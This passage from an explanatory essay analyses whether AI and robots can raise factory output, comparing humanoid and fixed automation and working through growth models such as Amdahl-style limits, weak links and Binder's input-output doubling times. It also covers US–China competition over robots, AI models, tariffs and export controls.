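The argument for human-shaped robots is that factories already suit people. A two-armed robot of roughly human size can use the same benches, trolleys and aisles, so the owner doesn't have to rebuild anything. It could sort parts in the morning and load a machine in the afternoon. A maker could also sell one model to thousands of customers and bring the price down, as carmakers do.

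Ben Armstrong, who heads MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told the New York Times that there are often simpler and cheaper ways to automate a basic task like sorting parts. He called humanoid robots "a million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs. Its product chief, Sterling Anderson, said hands are very useful in a car factory but "it's not clear that legs are". Renault has a headless robot for heavy lifting, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*.

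Hyundai is one of the companies pursuing humanoid robots most aggressively, but the robots already at work in its Georgia plant are not humanoid. Autonomous carts have largely replaced forklifts, four-legged robots look for flaws under car bodies, and flat wheeled robots carry finished cars to the testing stations.

Binder makes the best case for general-purpose machines, with or without legs. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but engineers had to program every movement in advance, which was expensive. If AI can control the machine, a factory can give it a new job without paying for all that engineering again. Binder doesn't expect the robots to look like people, and suggests mounting tools directly on an arm instead of making the robot hold them. Armstrong objects mainly to the shape and the price, so the two could agree on a cheap,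 trainable arm on wheels.

How often the job changes should decide between a fixed machine and a flexible one. Suppose a fixed robot cell costs $80,000 to install and $40,000 to rebuild for each new part, while a Digit costs $220,000 and needs $5,000 of retraining. Leaving upkeep aside, the two cost the same after four changes:

80,000 + 4 × 40,000 = 220,000 + 4 × 5,000 = 240,000

A car plant that makes the same body for years is better off with the fixed cell. A job shop that gets a new part every month would do much better with the flexible robot, provided the robot learns new parts as easily as the example assumes. No maker has shown that a robot can do this in a factory. If the flexible robot cost $90,000, it would be the better choice after a single change. The argument for humanoids therefore gets stronger as they become cheaper and more reliable, and many people who dismiss them are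 judging them at today's prices.

Both kinds of robot work better alongside trained workers. Armstrong says that in his research, productivity rose most at firms that combined automation with worker training.

### Firms that automated too early

General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment in the 1980s, much of it on automation meant to catch up with Japanese carmakers. Its Hamtramck plant in Detroit became notorious for robots that painted each other instead of the cars and for machines that broke windscreens. Meanwhile, GM and Toyota jointly ran a plant in Fremont with ordinary machinery, Toyota's production system and many workers from a factory GM had closed there. It became one of GM's most productive plants.

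Tesla later bought the Fremont building and repeated part of GM's mistake. In 2017 and 2018, it tried to automate nearly all of the Model 3's assembly. One robot often failed to pick up the fluffy fibreglass mats it was supposed to lay on battery packs. When engineers asked what the mats were for, they found that the car didn't need them. Tesla removed the robot and the mats, scrapped a complicated conveyor system, and built an extra assembly line in a tent outside, with more people and fewer machines.

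AI would have helped with only part of this. Robots that can see and adjust might have handled the mats better, as Aitu's do with cloth, and a flexible robot is easier to move to another job when a plan fails. But a better robot would still have been fitting a part the car didn't need. Factory engineers usually try to simplify a process before they automate it, and they have less reason to do so if a robot can already do a badly designed job. Tesla is now installing its Optimus line in the same building.

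### Factories without lights

A "dark factory" runs without people, so the owner can turn off the lights. The idea is older than today's AI. Since the early 2000s, the Japanese robot maker Fanuc has run production lines where robots build other robots, unattended for weeks at a time. In China, the best-known example is the smartphone plant Xiaomi opened in Beijing in 2024, which the company says can run around the clock without production workers.

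Dark factories that make phones show that full automation is possible for some products, but not that AI-driven robots can replace skilled workers. Fixed machines do most of the work, placing chips, fastening screws and moving parts along conveyors, while software schedules the work and cameras check the results. Engineers can design a phone so that machines can assemble it, and the plant then makes the same model in huge numbers. Technicians still repair the machines, bring in new products and deal with stoppages, often in a lit room next door. Companies that promote dark factories should publish the total number of people on the site and the cost of each phone, not the share of steps that machines perform.

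These plants are also rare. A country with 105 million manufacturing employees is not yet running most of its factories without workers. Automation has gone furthest in industries where wages are the smallest share of costs, such as chip making, so removing the last workers there would barely change the price of the product.

In a small factory, the largest gain might come from running the machines for more hours. The bracket factory's machines run 40 hours a week. If they ran all 168 hours without people, they would make 4.2 times as many brackets, and the machine cost per bracket would fall from $4.00 to about $0.95, or somewhat less because machines wear faster with use. That would save up to $3.05 per bracket in addition to the $6 saved on labour, minus the cost of the robots. The owner would also have to sell 420,000 brackets a year instead of 100,000, and find a mechanic willing to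 work at night.

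## How far can software alone raise physical output?

Better planning and control can raise a factory's output only until the work that software cannot do takes up nearly all of the production time. How soon that happens depends on how much of the work software can do and whether the workers it frees have machines to use. Economists who expect a low limit and researchers who expect output to double every year use much of the same arithmetic. They disagree mainly about how much physical work AI will take over.

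### The limit in one formula

Let *p* be the share of production time that software speeds up, and *s* the number of times faster that part becomes. Output then rises to this multiple of its old level:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

The first term, 1 − *p*, is the time that stays the same, and *p* / *s* is the time the rest takes after the speedup. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole program.

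Suppose the ten workers in the bracket factory spend 30 percent of their time on planning, programming machines and paperwork. Software that did all of this instantly would leave 70 percent of the work, so the same people could make 43 percent more brackets (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). If software could do 95 percent of the work, a twentieth would remain and output could rise twentyfold.

| Share of the time software reaches (*p*) | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Unlimited speed |
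|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 times | 1.37 times | 1.43 times |
| 60% | 1.43 times | 2.17 times | 2.5 times |
| 95% | 1.9 times | 6.9 times | 20 times |

When software can speed up only a small share *p* of the work, improving it soon adds little. If *p* is 30 percent, doing that share ten times faster raises output by 37 percent, and even an unlimited speed-up would raise it by only 43 percent. Increasing *p* matters far more. Going from 95 to 99 percent raises the limit on output from 20 to 100 times its original level.

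The formula assumes that the freed time goes into making more brackets. To do that, the factory needs spare time on its presses, 43 percent more steel and customers for the extra output. If it has all three and the software costs $20,000 a year, each bracket would cost $15.13 instead of $18. If the presses already run at full capacity, the owner saves some wages but makes no more brackets. The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another. On an assembly line where all the stations work at once, output depends on the slowest station, and speeding up any other station doesn't raise output.

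### Models in which more intelligence stops helping

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) applies this idea to the whole economy. It divides production into a physical sector, where people and machines act on the world, and an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely. Kording and Marinescu assume that AI may eventually do all the work in the intelligence sector. They say the price of AI for a given task has been halving about every six months, while American businesses' capital stock has grown by only 3.4 percent a year since 1987. They therefore treat physical production as almost fixed and examine what happens as AI becomes abundant.

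How far software alone can raise physical output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At zero, it can't do so at all, as with left and right shoes. Above 1, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other. Nobody has measured this elasticity for physical work and intelligence, so Kording and Marinescu use 0.6, the middle of the 0.5 to 0.7 range for machines and labour in American manufacturing. At that value, output rises towards a ceiling however much AI the economy adds. In a factory, smarter controllers can raise throughput and cut scrap, but only up to the mechanical limits of the machines.

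Kording and Marinescu's evidence is consistent with a limit on how much software alone can raise output, but doesn't prove one. Computers and the internet added at most about one percentage point a year to growth at their peak, and Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved around 3 percent of their time. The figures would be similar if firms had only begun to learn how to use the technology. They also cite the modest careers of some children with very high IQs, but differences between people are weak evidence of what a factory could do with thousands of tireless AI engineers.

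Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, split production into many tasks and treat each one as essential. They call the slowest tasks "weak links", because total output can't rise far above what those tasks allow. They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. If machines did some tasks without limit, and nothing else changed, output would rise to

(1 / (1 − *p*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

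times its old level, where *σ* is the elasticity and *p* is now the tasks' share of all costs. At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the formula gives the same result as the first one with unlimited speed.

| Elasticity | Software (2% of GDP) | Half of all labour (a third of GDP) | 95% of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, used by Jones and Tonetti | 1.01 times | 1.19 times | 3.6 times |
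| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| 0.6, used by Kording and Marinescu | 1.03 times | 1.84 times | 89 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |

With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, AI that did all desk work perfectly and for free would raise GDP by less than a fifth. With Kording and Marinescu's, the gain would be more than four times as large. The evidence for any particular value is thin, because economists estimate these elasticities from fairly small changes in wages and machine prices, then use them to predict what would happen if the price of intelligence fell almost to zero. Jones and Tonetti have one good piece of evidence for a low value. The share of business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, even though computing power grew immensely. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent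 a growing share on them.

### Where the freed workers go

Suppose machines, desk labour and physical labour each account for a third of costs, the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.3, and AI does all the desk work without limit. The formula then gives a gain in output of less than a fifth if the displaced desk workers do no other work. The gain is much larger if they take up physical work.

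| What else changes | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.19 times |
| Desk workers double the physical workforce | 1.48 times |
| The number of machines doubles too | 2.4 times |

Software alone could produce the first gain. The second requires people to retrain, and assumes that a former accountant would weld as well as existing welders. The third requires twice as many machines, which would take about 21 years at the rate American capital has grown since 1987. Most of the dispute about AI and physical output is over whether capital could grow faster.

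Historical estimates suggest that machines matter more than the first two rows imply. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 percent of the growth in American businesses' total factor productivity since 1950 would have disappeared if firms had never moved any more tasks from people to machines. In the car industry, they estimate that freezing automation in 1987 would have eliminated 57 percent of productivity growth over the next 30 years. The weak links would have limited the gains from better machines doing the same tasks. Their measure of automation is fragile, however, because they asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated and when. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the estimated gap between how fast machines and people improve each year falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1 for business as a whole, and from 5.5 to 1.4 for carmaking.

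The model projects two very different futures. If automation continues at its past pace, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and accelerates without limit around 2060, provided that machines eventually do every task. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only after "the vast majority of the weak links" have gone.

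Critics accept much of the model but reject its timeline. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor puts growth in the fastest of these scenarios at 13 percent by 2040, but expects at least 30 percent by then because automation will come earlier. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes the disagreement largely to bottlenecks, which economists regard as a serious constraint on growth. Evidence from factories can't settle this yet because few AI-driven robots do more than move parts.

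### An economy that builds its own machines

The strongest argument for rapid growth assumes an economy in which the number of workers no longer limits how many machines are worth having. Today a firm that doubled its machines would have nobody to run half of them. If robots ran the machines, and other robots built both, the stock of machines and robots could grow as fast as it could copy itself.

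Binder calculates that speed with input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Government statisticians ask firms what they buy and from which industries, and add up the answers in a table. The column for carmaking lists how much steel, glass, electricity and trucking goes into a dollar's worth of cars. Leontief used such tables in 1945 to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

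A table with a single industry shows how growth follows from this. Imagine an automated economy that makes only machines:

- Machines worth $100 turn out $120 worth of machines and parts a year.
- $40 of that goes back in as parts and power.
- $10 replaces machines that have worn out.
- The remaining $70 adds to the stock.

The stock of machines grows by 70 percent a year, and since new machines start work at once, it doubles in about 12 months. If people took half of the $70 for themselves, it would double in about two years.

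Binder does this for about 400 industries in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), using American tables for 2017 to find the fastest rate at which all of them could expand together. He adds data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the tables, on the machines and buildings each industry owns. The privately owned ones are worth about $27 trillion, and the total is about $34 trillion with roads, water systems and public power plants. He uses the same $30,000 robot as in his payback example and counts it as about four workers.

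| What the calculation includes | Doubling time, plants used as today | Doubling time, plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Plus time to build and install | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Plus ordinary consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

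Binder's results hold up well when he changes the assumptions. With robots and computing ten times as expensive, an economy that used its plants as it does today would still double in just over two years, before counting the other delays. Similar calculations for 16 rich countries, including the United States, give an average doubling time of 1.3 years. Metals aren't much of an obstacle, but cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown several times over. An economy running on nuclear or solar power would double in about a year and a half, though the solar figure includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder accepts is too little.

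In such an economy, machinery would grow from about 1 percent of output to 17 percent and construction from 5 to 20 percent, while most consumer goods and services would disappear from the calculation. This answers part of the weak-links argument. Jones and Tonetti give kindergarten teaching and dementia care as examples of tasks that may resist automation, but neither would slow steel production. Another of their examples, rewiring a renovated building, is closer to the work a fast-growing economy would need.

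Binder replies that the workers AI frees from other work could do such tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. This is the first formula with *p* at 95 percent, and it assumes people can switch jobs. Twenty times as much output would need twenty times as many electricians, or whoever does the remaining task, so laid-off office workers would have to become competent at that work quickly.

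Chips are a harder case. In the comments on the first post of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader argued that it might be impossible to multiply the most advanced chip factories so fast, however much investors spent. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs and that producers could make up for long waits by building more capacity, but he conceded that a chip bottleneck might be hidden inside one of the model's larger industries.

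### Two rough routes to one year

In a paper for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI-directed workers could raise physical output tenfold. They also use two methods to estimate how long the number of robots could then take to double, and both give about a year.

The paper's preferred method compares what American factories produce with what they own. In 2022 manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they have. The paper prints both figures in billions, which can't be right, since $2.6 billion would cover only about one day's pay and benefits for the country's manufacturing employees. In trillions, the value added fits the $2.9 trillion recorded for 2023, and the capital is a plausible fifth of the $27 trillion of private capital in Binder's data. The paper also misprints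 the formula for the doubling time as value added divided by capital, but uses the correct version to reach two years.

The two-year figure is rough. New machines could start producing within the two years, which would cut the time to 1.4 years if owners reinvested everything. If a tenth of the capital also wore out each year, the time would rise to 1.8 years. Unlike Binder's calculation, this one leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories. Davidson and Hadshar get from two years to "roughly 1 year or less" by assuming that plants would run day and night and that AI managers could make them two to four times as productive. The official data support about two years, and the adjustments to that figure depend on judgement.

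Davidson and Hadshar's second method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three shifts and was twice as productive as an average worker would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because the robots would need new factories and builders charge more to work fast, then halve it because AI would do the design and management that people do now. They trust this method less than their first. For comparison, the number of robots in the world last took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two.

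Both papers assume that machines can do the physical work. Davidson and Hadshar begin at the point where AI controls robots as well as people control their bodies, and Binder begins with AGI. In the first formula, this means *p* is 1, people have nothing left to do, and the only limit is how fast machines can build machines. Neither estimate therefore applies to a country whose AI can plan a factory but can't do the physical work in it.

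*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews several growth models. In one of them, AI workers cost about $15,000 each in computing, and growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the economy invests at least a fifth of its output. This result requires AI workers to be able to replace people in every kind of job. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation and such growth by the end of the century at about even, and they list energy, land and capital among the things that might prevent it.

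### Why the first doubling takes longest

Even with capable robots, the American economy could not immediately start doubling every year, because too much of its output is things like restaurant meals and too little is things like machine tools. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore starts from what American industries produce today. It assumes that a planner directs investment as well as possible while people keep consuming what they do now.

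Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth would need. Electricity and other utilities take the longest to double, because the industry is already large and power plants need a lot of capital. Everything else needs energy, so Binder uses utilities as his best single measure of the economy's size.

| Utilities output | Plants used as today | Plants running day and night |
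|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These times leave out construction. With realistic building times, the first doubling takes about 4 years instead of 2.4, even if plants run day and night, and 4 to 5 years with more ordinary levels of saving. If building took a year and people saved 30 percent of income, it would take nearly 7 years. Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years, so he doesn't think the number of robots is the main constraint. Scrapping houses and shops for parts would save a few months at most, because most buildings are in use and houses contribute little to making steel.

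Binder also uses a simpler model in which investors build a separate robot economy alongside the existing one. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13 percent of GDP in it each year, and in about twelve if they invest 0.1 percent. The much smaller investment delays the doubling by only about seven years because the robot economy keeps compounding.

In both versions, robots can do any job on the first day. Binder points out that investors may hesitate at first, which would add time, and that the economy may already have shifted towards automation by then, which would save some. He doesn't estimate how long the robots will take to arrive.

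### Waiting for plants, machines and permits

Construction times have only a moderate effect on Binder's result. Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* reports that American manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take an average of 25.6 months to complete. Builders pay for materials gradually, so the typical dollar is spent about half that time, or 13 months, before the project produces anything. In Binder's model, a delay of a year for buildings and about five weeks for equipment lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 14.

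Waiting lists are harder to allow for. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the time producers spend making each item and deliberately excludes the time customers spend waiting.

| Item | Time to make or build | What customers face today |
|---|---|---|
| Large factory | 168 days at best (Tesla in Shanghai) | Usually one to two years |
| Standard machinery | – | Weeks |
| Specialised machinery | – | Sometimes over a year |
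| Power transformer | 3 months | Several years |
| Ship | 12 months for the hull | Several years |
| Advanced chip | 90 days for the wafer | Varies with demand |

The model also sets the time for permits to zero. Binder argues that queues form when demand outruns capacity, and that an economy growing this fast would build the capacity. That makes sense for an economy that has already automated its transformer plants, but a manufacturer planning a new site in 2026 has to join the queue.

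Software can't shorten a long order backlog much unless the supplier also expands. Suppose a transformer maker produces 100 units a year, receives 100 new orders a year and has a backlog of 300. Better scheduling that raised output by 10 percent would clear the backlog in 30 years, while a new production line that raised output by half would clear it in six.

A new line also needs machine tools from another firm, which faces the same problem. AI can help with permits by drafting applications and checking designs against the rules. The time saved depends on how much of the delay comes from paperwork, because software has little influence over officials, neighbours and courts.

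### What software can do with the machines already there

Software can now help with production plans, machine programs and the design of parts, fixtures and dies, which make up much of the work done before anyone cuts metal. The following example uses invented hours but typical steps to illustrate how much time this could save a job shop.

| Step for a new part | Hours | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
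| Quote, drawing and schedule | 3 | Nearly all of it |
| Design of the fixture that holds the part | 2 | Most of it |
| Machine program | 4 | Most of it |
| Set-up and test piece | 5 | Advise the machinist |
| Cutting | 12 | Shorten it slightly |
| Checking and finishing | 4 | Some of the checking |

The first three steps take 9 of the 30 hours, or 30 percent. If one machinist does all the work now, software that did those steps instantly would let the shop handle 43 percent more new parts. But if the customer ordered nine more batches of the same part, the shop would not need to design or program anything again. The ten batches would take 219 hours, and saving the same 9 hours would raise output by only 4 percent. Software that designs and programs is therefore most valuable to job shops, toolmakers and firms developing new products.

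The machine may also be what limits output. In this shop, set-up and cutting keep it busy for 17 hours per batch, and a programmer can prepare the next job while it runs. Instant programming would then get the first order out sooner without raising total output. A better program that cut the metal in 10 hours instead of 12 would raise output by 13 percent, because each batch would take 15 hours of machine time instead of 17.

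A whole industry could gain in a similar way if its weaker plants copied the best ones. In the third part of his series, Binder estimates that plants at the 90th percentile of their industry get roughly 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. He attributes about a third of the spread to management, research, information technology and workers' education, which he thinks AGI could supply, and the rest to prices, location and errors in the data. Closing that third would give the average plant about 12 percent more output from the same machines and materials. This is far below the threefold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect from better-run firms, even though Binder expects the economy to double every year once robots do the work.

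Using idle machines could also raise output. Binder's growth rate rises by about a quarter if every plant runs at full capacity during the hours it already staffs. Better scheduling could achieve part of that gain, but many machines stand idle because firms have too few orders.

If the software cost $20,000 a year and the factory sold the extra brackets, a 12 percent rise in output would lower the cost of each bracket from $18 to $17.11. If software helped engineers design a lighter bracket that needed 10 percent less steel, power and services, the factory would save almost as much, 80 cents per bracket, without having to find new customers.

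## Would AI narrow the gap with China or widen it?

Both countries can buy AI, so it would narrow the gap only if the United States gained more from it than China did. AI would probably shrink the part of the gap that comes from wages, because American factories pay higher wages and so would save more by replacing workers. It could also widen the part that comes from scale, because China has more robots, suppliers and large plants for AI to improve.

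### Saving labour where it is expensive

Suppose an item takes ten hours of work in either country, and an hour of labour costs $30 in the United States and $7 in China. The labour in each item costs $300 in the United States and $70 in China, a difference of $230. If the same software and robots halve the hours in both countries, the costs fall to $150 and $35, and the difference falls to $115. American labour still costs more than four times as much per item, but labour is only part of the total cost. If materials and other costs come to $400 in both countries, the American item goes from being 49 percent more expensive than the Chinese one to 26 percent more expensive.

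The gap would narrow even if American factories used AI only as well as Chinese ones. It would also narrow if Chinese workers were slower. If they needed 20 hours, the gap would fall from $160 to $80.

The example treats the technology as free, though, and its price could differ between the countries.

| Cost of the technology that halves the hours | Labour and machines, US | Labour and machines, China | Difference |
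|---|---|---|---|
| No such technology | $300 | $70 | $230 |
| Free in both countries | $150 | $35 | $115 |
| $60 an item in both countries | $210 | $70 | $140 |
| $60 an item in the US, $25 in China | $210 | $60 | $150 |

In the third row, a Chinese factory would spend $60 to save $35, so it keeps its workers. The last row is probably closer to reality. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the materials for a robot arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States. RUSI, a British defence think tank, puts the cost of parts for Western robots at nearly three times the Chinese figure. Even so, the difference in the last row is a third smaller than before the technology arrived, so AI could still narrow the gap even if robots are cheaper in China.

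High wages should also lead American factories to automate sooner. Coefficient Giving's *catchup growth technical note* gives a formula for how many years a lower-wage economy lags behind a richer one:

*D* = (1/*λ*) × ln[(*ω*P/*c*P) / (*ω*F/*c*F)]

If machine costs halve every two years and labour per unit costs half as much in China as in the United States, Chinese factories automate two years later than American ones. If the extra cost of putting a machine to work is also half as much in China, the lag disappears. If that extra cost is a third as much, China automates first by about a year.

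Chinese factories install about nine times as many robots a year as American ones, so low wages have evidently not deterred them much. Labour shortages are part of the reason they install so many. Lou Lingtong, whose company Aitu makes sewing robots, told Xinhua that far more garment workers retire or leave each year than robots replace. A factory that can't recruit weighs the cost of a robot against lost orders as well as against a $7 wage.

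Software could narrow the gap in development time in the same way. Wang's rule of thumb is that American, German and Japanese carmakers take five years to turn a new design into a car on the road, while Chinese firms take about 18 months. If AI halved both, the difference would fall from 42 months to 21. But design work has to wait for physical tests and new tooling, and Chinese firms have many suppliers who can make a changed part quickly, so the slower firms might not halve their time.

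### What a lead in AI models is worth

American companies have the best AI models and spend much more on computing power. Froman's *China, the United States, and the AI Race* cites a 2025 American government evaluation in which the best American model beat the best Chinese one, DeepSeek V3.1, on almost every test, and by 20 percent on software engineering. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that American technology firms have committed more than $800 billion a year to AI for 2025 to 2027, and that China's building programme is a fraction of that size.

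America's lead in AI models is now short, however. Graylin estimates that it has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington has tightened its controls on chips. Graylin wants those controls narrowed, so he has a reason to stress how little they achieved, but Wang also expects Chinese labs to follow American ones closely. Wang adds that China's one advantage in computing is electricity. Its generating capacity grew from a third of America's in 2000 to more than two and a half times America's in 2024.

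A lead of a few months in AI matters little in a factory. The American firms that had adopted AI by 2017 had probably not recovered their lost productivity four years later, so a Chinese rival that got the same software three months after them would have plenty of time to catch up. Most factories also don't need the best model. Froman notes that Chinese industry uses smaller AI systems that need far less computing power than a leading chatbot. Many Chinese models are free to download, and Graylin says the newest cost about a tenth as much to use as American ones. A plant can run a downloaded model on its own computers and keep its production data private. American plants can do this too, which is another reason to expect similar software in both countries.

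America's lead in AI would matter more if only the very best models could control a robot well enough to be useful. Casado and Neuberger argue that America's strength in AI software carries over to robotics, and CSIS ranks American universities first in robotics research, although it says the country's talent is scattered among firms and institutions that don't coordinate. But an American company with the only capable model would make more money by selling it to factories everywhere, so Washington would have to restrict sales to keep the advantage at home. That is conceivable, since Binder reports that the government briefly put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

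### Why China has more for AI to improve

Software that controls machines is worth more to a country with more machines. If better software got 10 percent more work out of every industrial robot, China would gain the equivalent of about 200,000 robots and the United States about 40,000. China's manufacturing output is only about 1.6 times that of the United States by value, so its gain per dollar of output would be three times as large. Adjusting for lower Chinese prices would halve that ratio but still leave China ahead. The United States would gain more per worker because its factories have more robots per employee.

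AI software also costs less per part in a larger factory. Suppose a system for making brackets costs $2 million to develop and install and lasts five years. It would add $4 to the cost of each bracket at a factory making 100,000 a year, but 20 cents at a rival making 2 million. TRAILS's *AI-Enabled Manufacturing Will Change How, When and Where Goods Are Made*, by two policy researchers, argues that only large companies can afford such investments and that China may be the country best placed to benefit. The argument applies better to systems built for a single plant than to software sold to thousands of plants, because the vendor of a scheduling program spreads its development cost over all its customers, including small American ones. China also has many small factories that face the same high cost per part.

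The advantage of size is easiest to see in new Chinese plants. Grant-Chapman and colleagues describe a car factory that Chang'An opened in Chongqing in 2024, with more than 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles. They report that it completes a car every 60 seconds at 20 percent less cost than traditional methods. Pay is only about 12 percent of the value of shipments in American transport equipment manufacturing, so a 20 percent saving must come largely from something other than plant wages, such as less scrap, newer equipment or higher volume. An American carmaker could build a similar factory, but it would pay more for the robots and would need to sell several hundred thousand cars a year to keep the factory busy.

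Wang makes the same argument more broadly. When people tell him that automation will save American manufacturers, he answers that Chinese factories are often ahead already, which may be true of the leading ones, and that they can supply more data for training AI. He warns against using automation as "an excuse for magical thinking" instead of doing the hard work of building capacity.

The argument about data, which Casado and Neuberger also make, deserves some caution. Most of China's 2 million factory robots repeat programmed movements, and a model learns very little about handling unfamiliar objects from an arm that repeats the same weld. The useful data come from robots that learn, and there are few of those anywhere. Gasgoo's *Two government agencies move to accelerate humanoid robot development* (2026) estimates that the industry has less than a hundredth of the real-world robot data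 it needs, and reports that data from different Chinese training centres are often incompatible. China leads in the robots that could collect such data. Chinese firms made close to 90 percent of the humanoid robots sold in 2025, by RUSI's figures, and all American makers combined sold fewer than 500.

It is unclear whether AI guidance for workers would help the United States or China more. The United States has lost more process knowledge, so it has more to regain from software that passes this knowledge on. But China has eight times as many manufacturing employees, and its average factory is much further behind its best ones than in the United States, so its ordinary plants have more room to catch up.

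### Beijing's programme

China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) makes robotics part of a strategy to upgrade older industries and expand high-tech ones. Grant-Chapman and colleagues expect state support for robots to grow under the plan. According to Froman, China also aims for AI to be used in 70 percent of key sectors by 2027, 90 percent by 2030 and all of them by 2035. The United States has no equivalent targets. The Chinese industry ministry estimated that more than 60 percent of large manufacturers would have adopted some form of AI by the end of 2025. That is far above American survey figures, but it covers only large firms, and "some form" of AI can include very minor uses. Such figures also depend on how the question is worded, and a change of wording more than doubled reported use in the American surveys.

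The programme for humanoid robots began in June 2026, when the industry ministry and the agency that supervises state-owned companies told ten provinces and cities, along with the central state companies, to take part. *From dance to factory floor* (Tian, 2026) reports that local governments and state firms must test and deploy the robots this year. The goal is to find more than 100 valuable uses and be able to deploy robots "on a scale of 10,000 units", in Gasgoo's translation. Xinhua also describes the target as a capacity to deploy. China Economic Review's *China targets 10,000 commercially deployed humanoid robots by end-2026* (2026) instead describes it as more than 10,000 robots in commercial use, which would be harder to achieve.

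Even 10,000 humanoids would equal only 3 percent of the industrial robots China installed in 2025, and many of the humanoids will go to shops, restaurants and warehouses. Their main value may be the data they collect. If each recorded eight hours of useful data a day, the 10,000 would produce about 900 times as much as the training centre in Cixi.

Officials already expect more, forecasting that China will make over 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026. *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Wei Wei of the industry ministry said in October that Chinese firms had made more than 40,000 by the end of June. Even if they made all of those in 2026, they would need to make about 60,000 more in the second half of the year. Counterpoint Research counted little more than 16,000 shipped worldwide from July to September. Either the ministry defines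 humanoid robots more broadly, or makers are building many robots that they haven't shipped, or the forecast is much too high.

### Washington's measures

President Trump declared in a proclamation of 28 October that imported robots and industrial machines threaten national security, but he set no tariffs (White House, *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* that the commerce secretary and the trade representative must negotiate with countries of their choice and report within 180 days. If the talks fail, Trump can impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or start a programme to encourage investment in American production.

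A tariff on robots would protect American robot makers at the expense of the factories that buy robots. The White House says the country imports most types of robots and industrial machinery. In the two-country example, a 25 percent tariff on the $60 of machines would raise their cost to $75 an item, and the American factory's saving would fall from $90 to $75. A tariff could help in the long run if it led firms to build robots in the United States at a competitive price, but that would take years. Sun (2026) calculates in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* that the country imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion of machine tools it bought in 2025. Domestic output would have to grow by 63 to 83 percent to replace those imports, and for some precision machines Sun found no American firm that builds them in volume.

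In November the Trump administration also proposed broader tariffs on 14 economies, including 20 percent on Chinese goods, according to IndustryWeek's *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China* (2026). The new tariffs could take effect as early as January and would not be added to higher tariffs that already apply to particular industries. Tariffs like these narrow the price gap for American customers but not the gap in production costs. They don't help American exports, and they make imported parts more expensive for American factories.

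The controls on chip exports target China's AI labs and affect its factories only indirectly. Graylin says they have left Chinese chip makers one or two generations behind but have also pushed them to develop alternatives. In 2026 Washington allowed sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, but Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying it, and remarks by the US commerce secretary suggested that China had bought none. Since industrial AI needs less computing power than the leading chatbots, the controls probably slow China's labs more than its factories.

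China has its own controls that could hurt American robot makers more directly. In October 2025 it announced restrictions on rare-earth magnets, which robots need for their motors, and on the technology for making the magnets. Froman reports that the rules were meant to cover foreign products containing as little as 0.1 percent Chinese heavy rare earths. Wang says Trump retreated from tariffs of about 150 percent earlier that year because China withheld magnets.

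### Have targets and subsidies worked?

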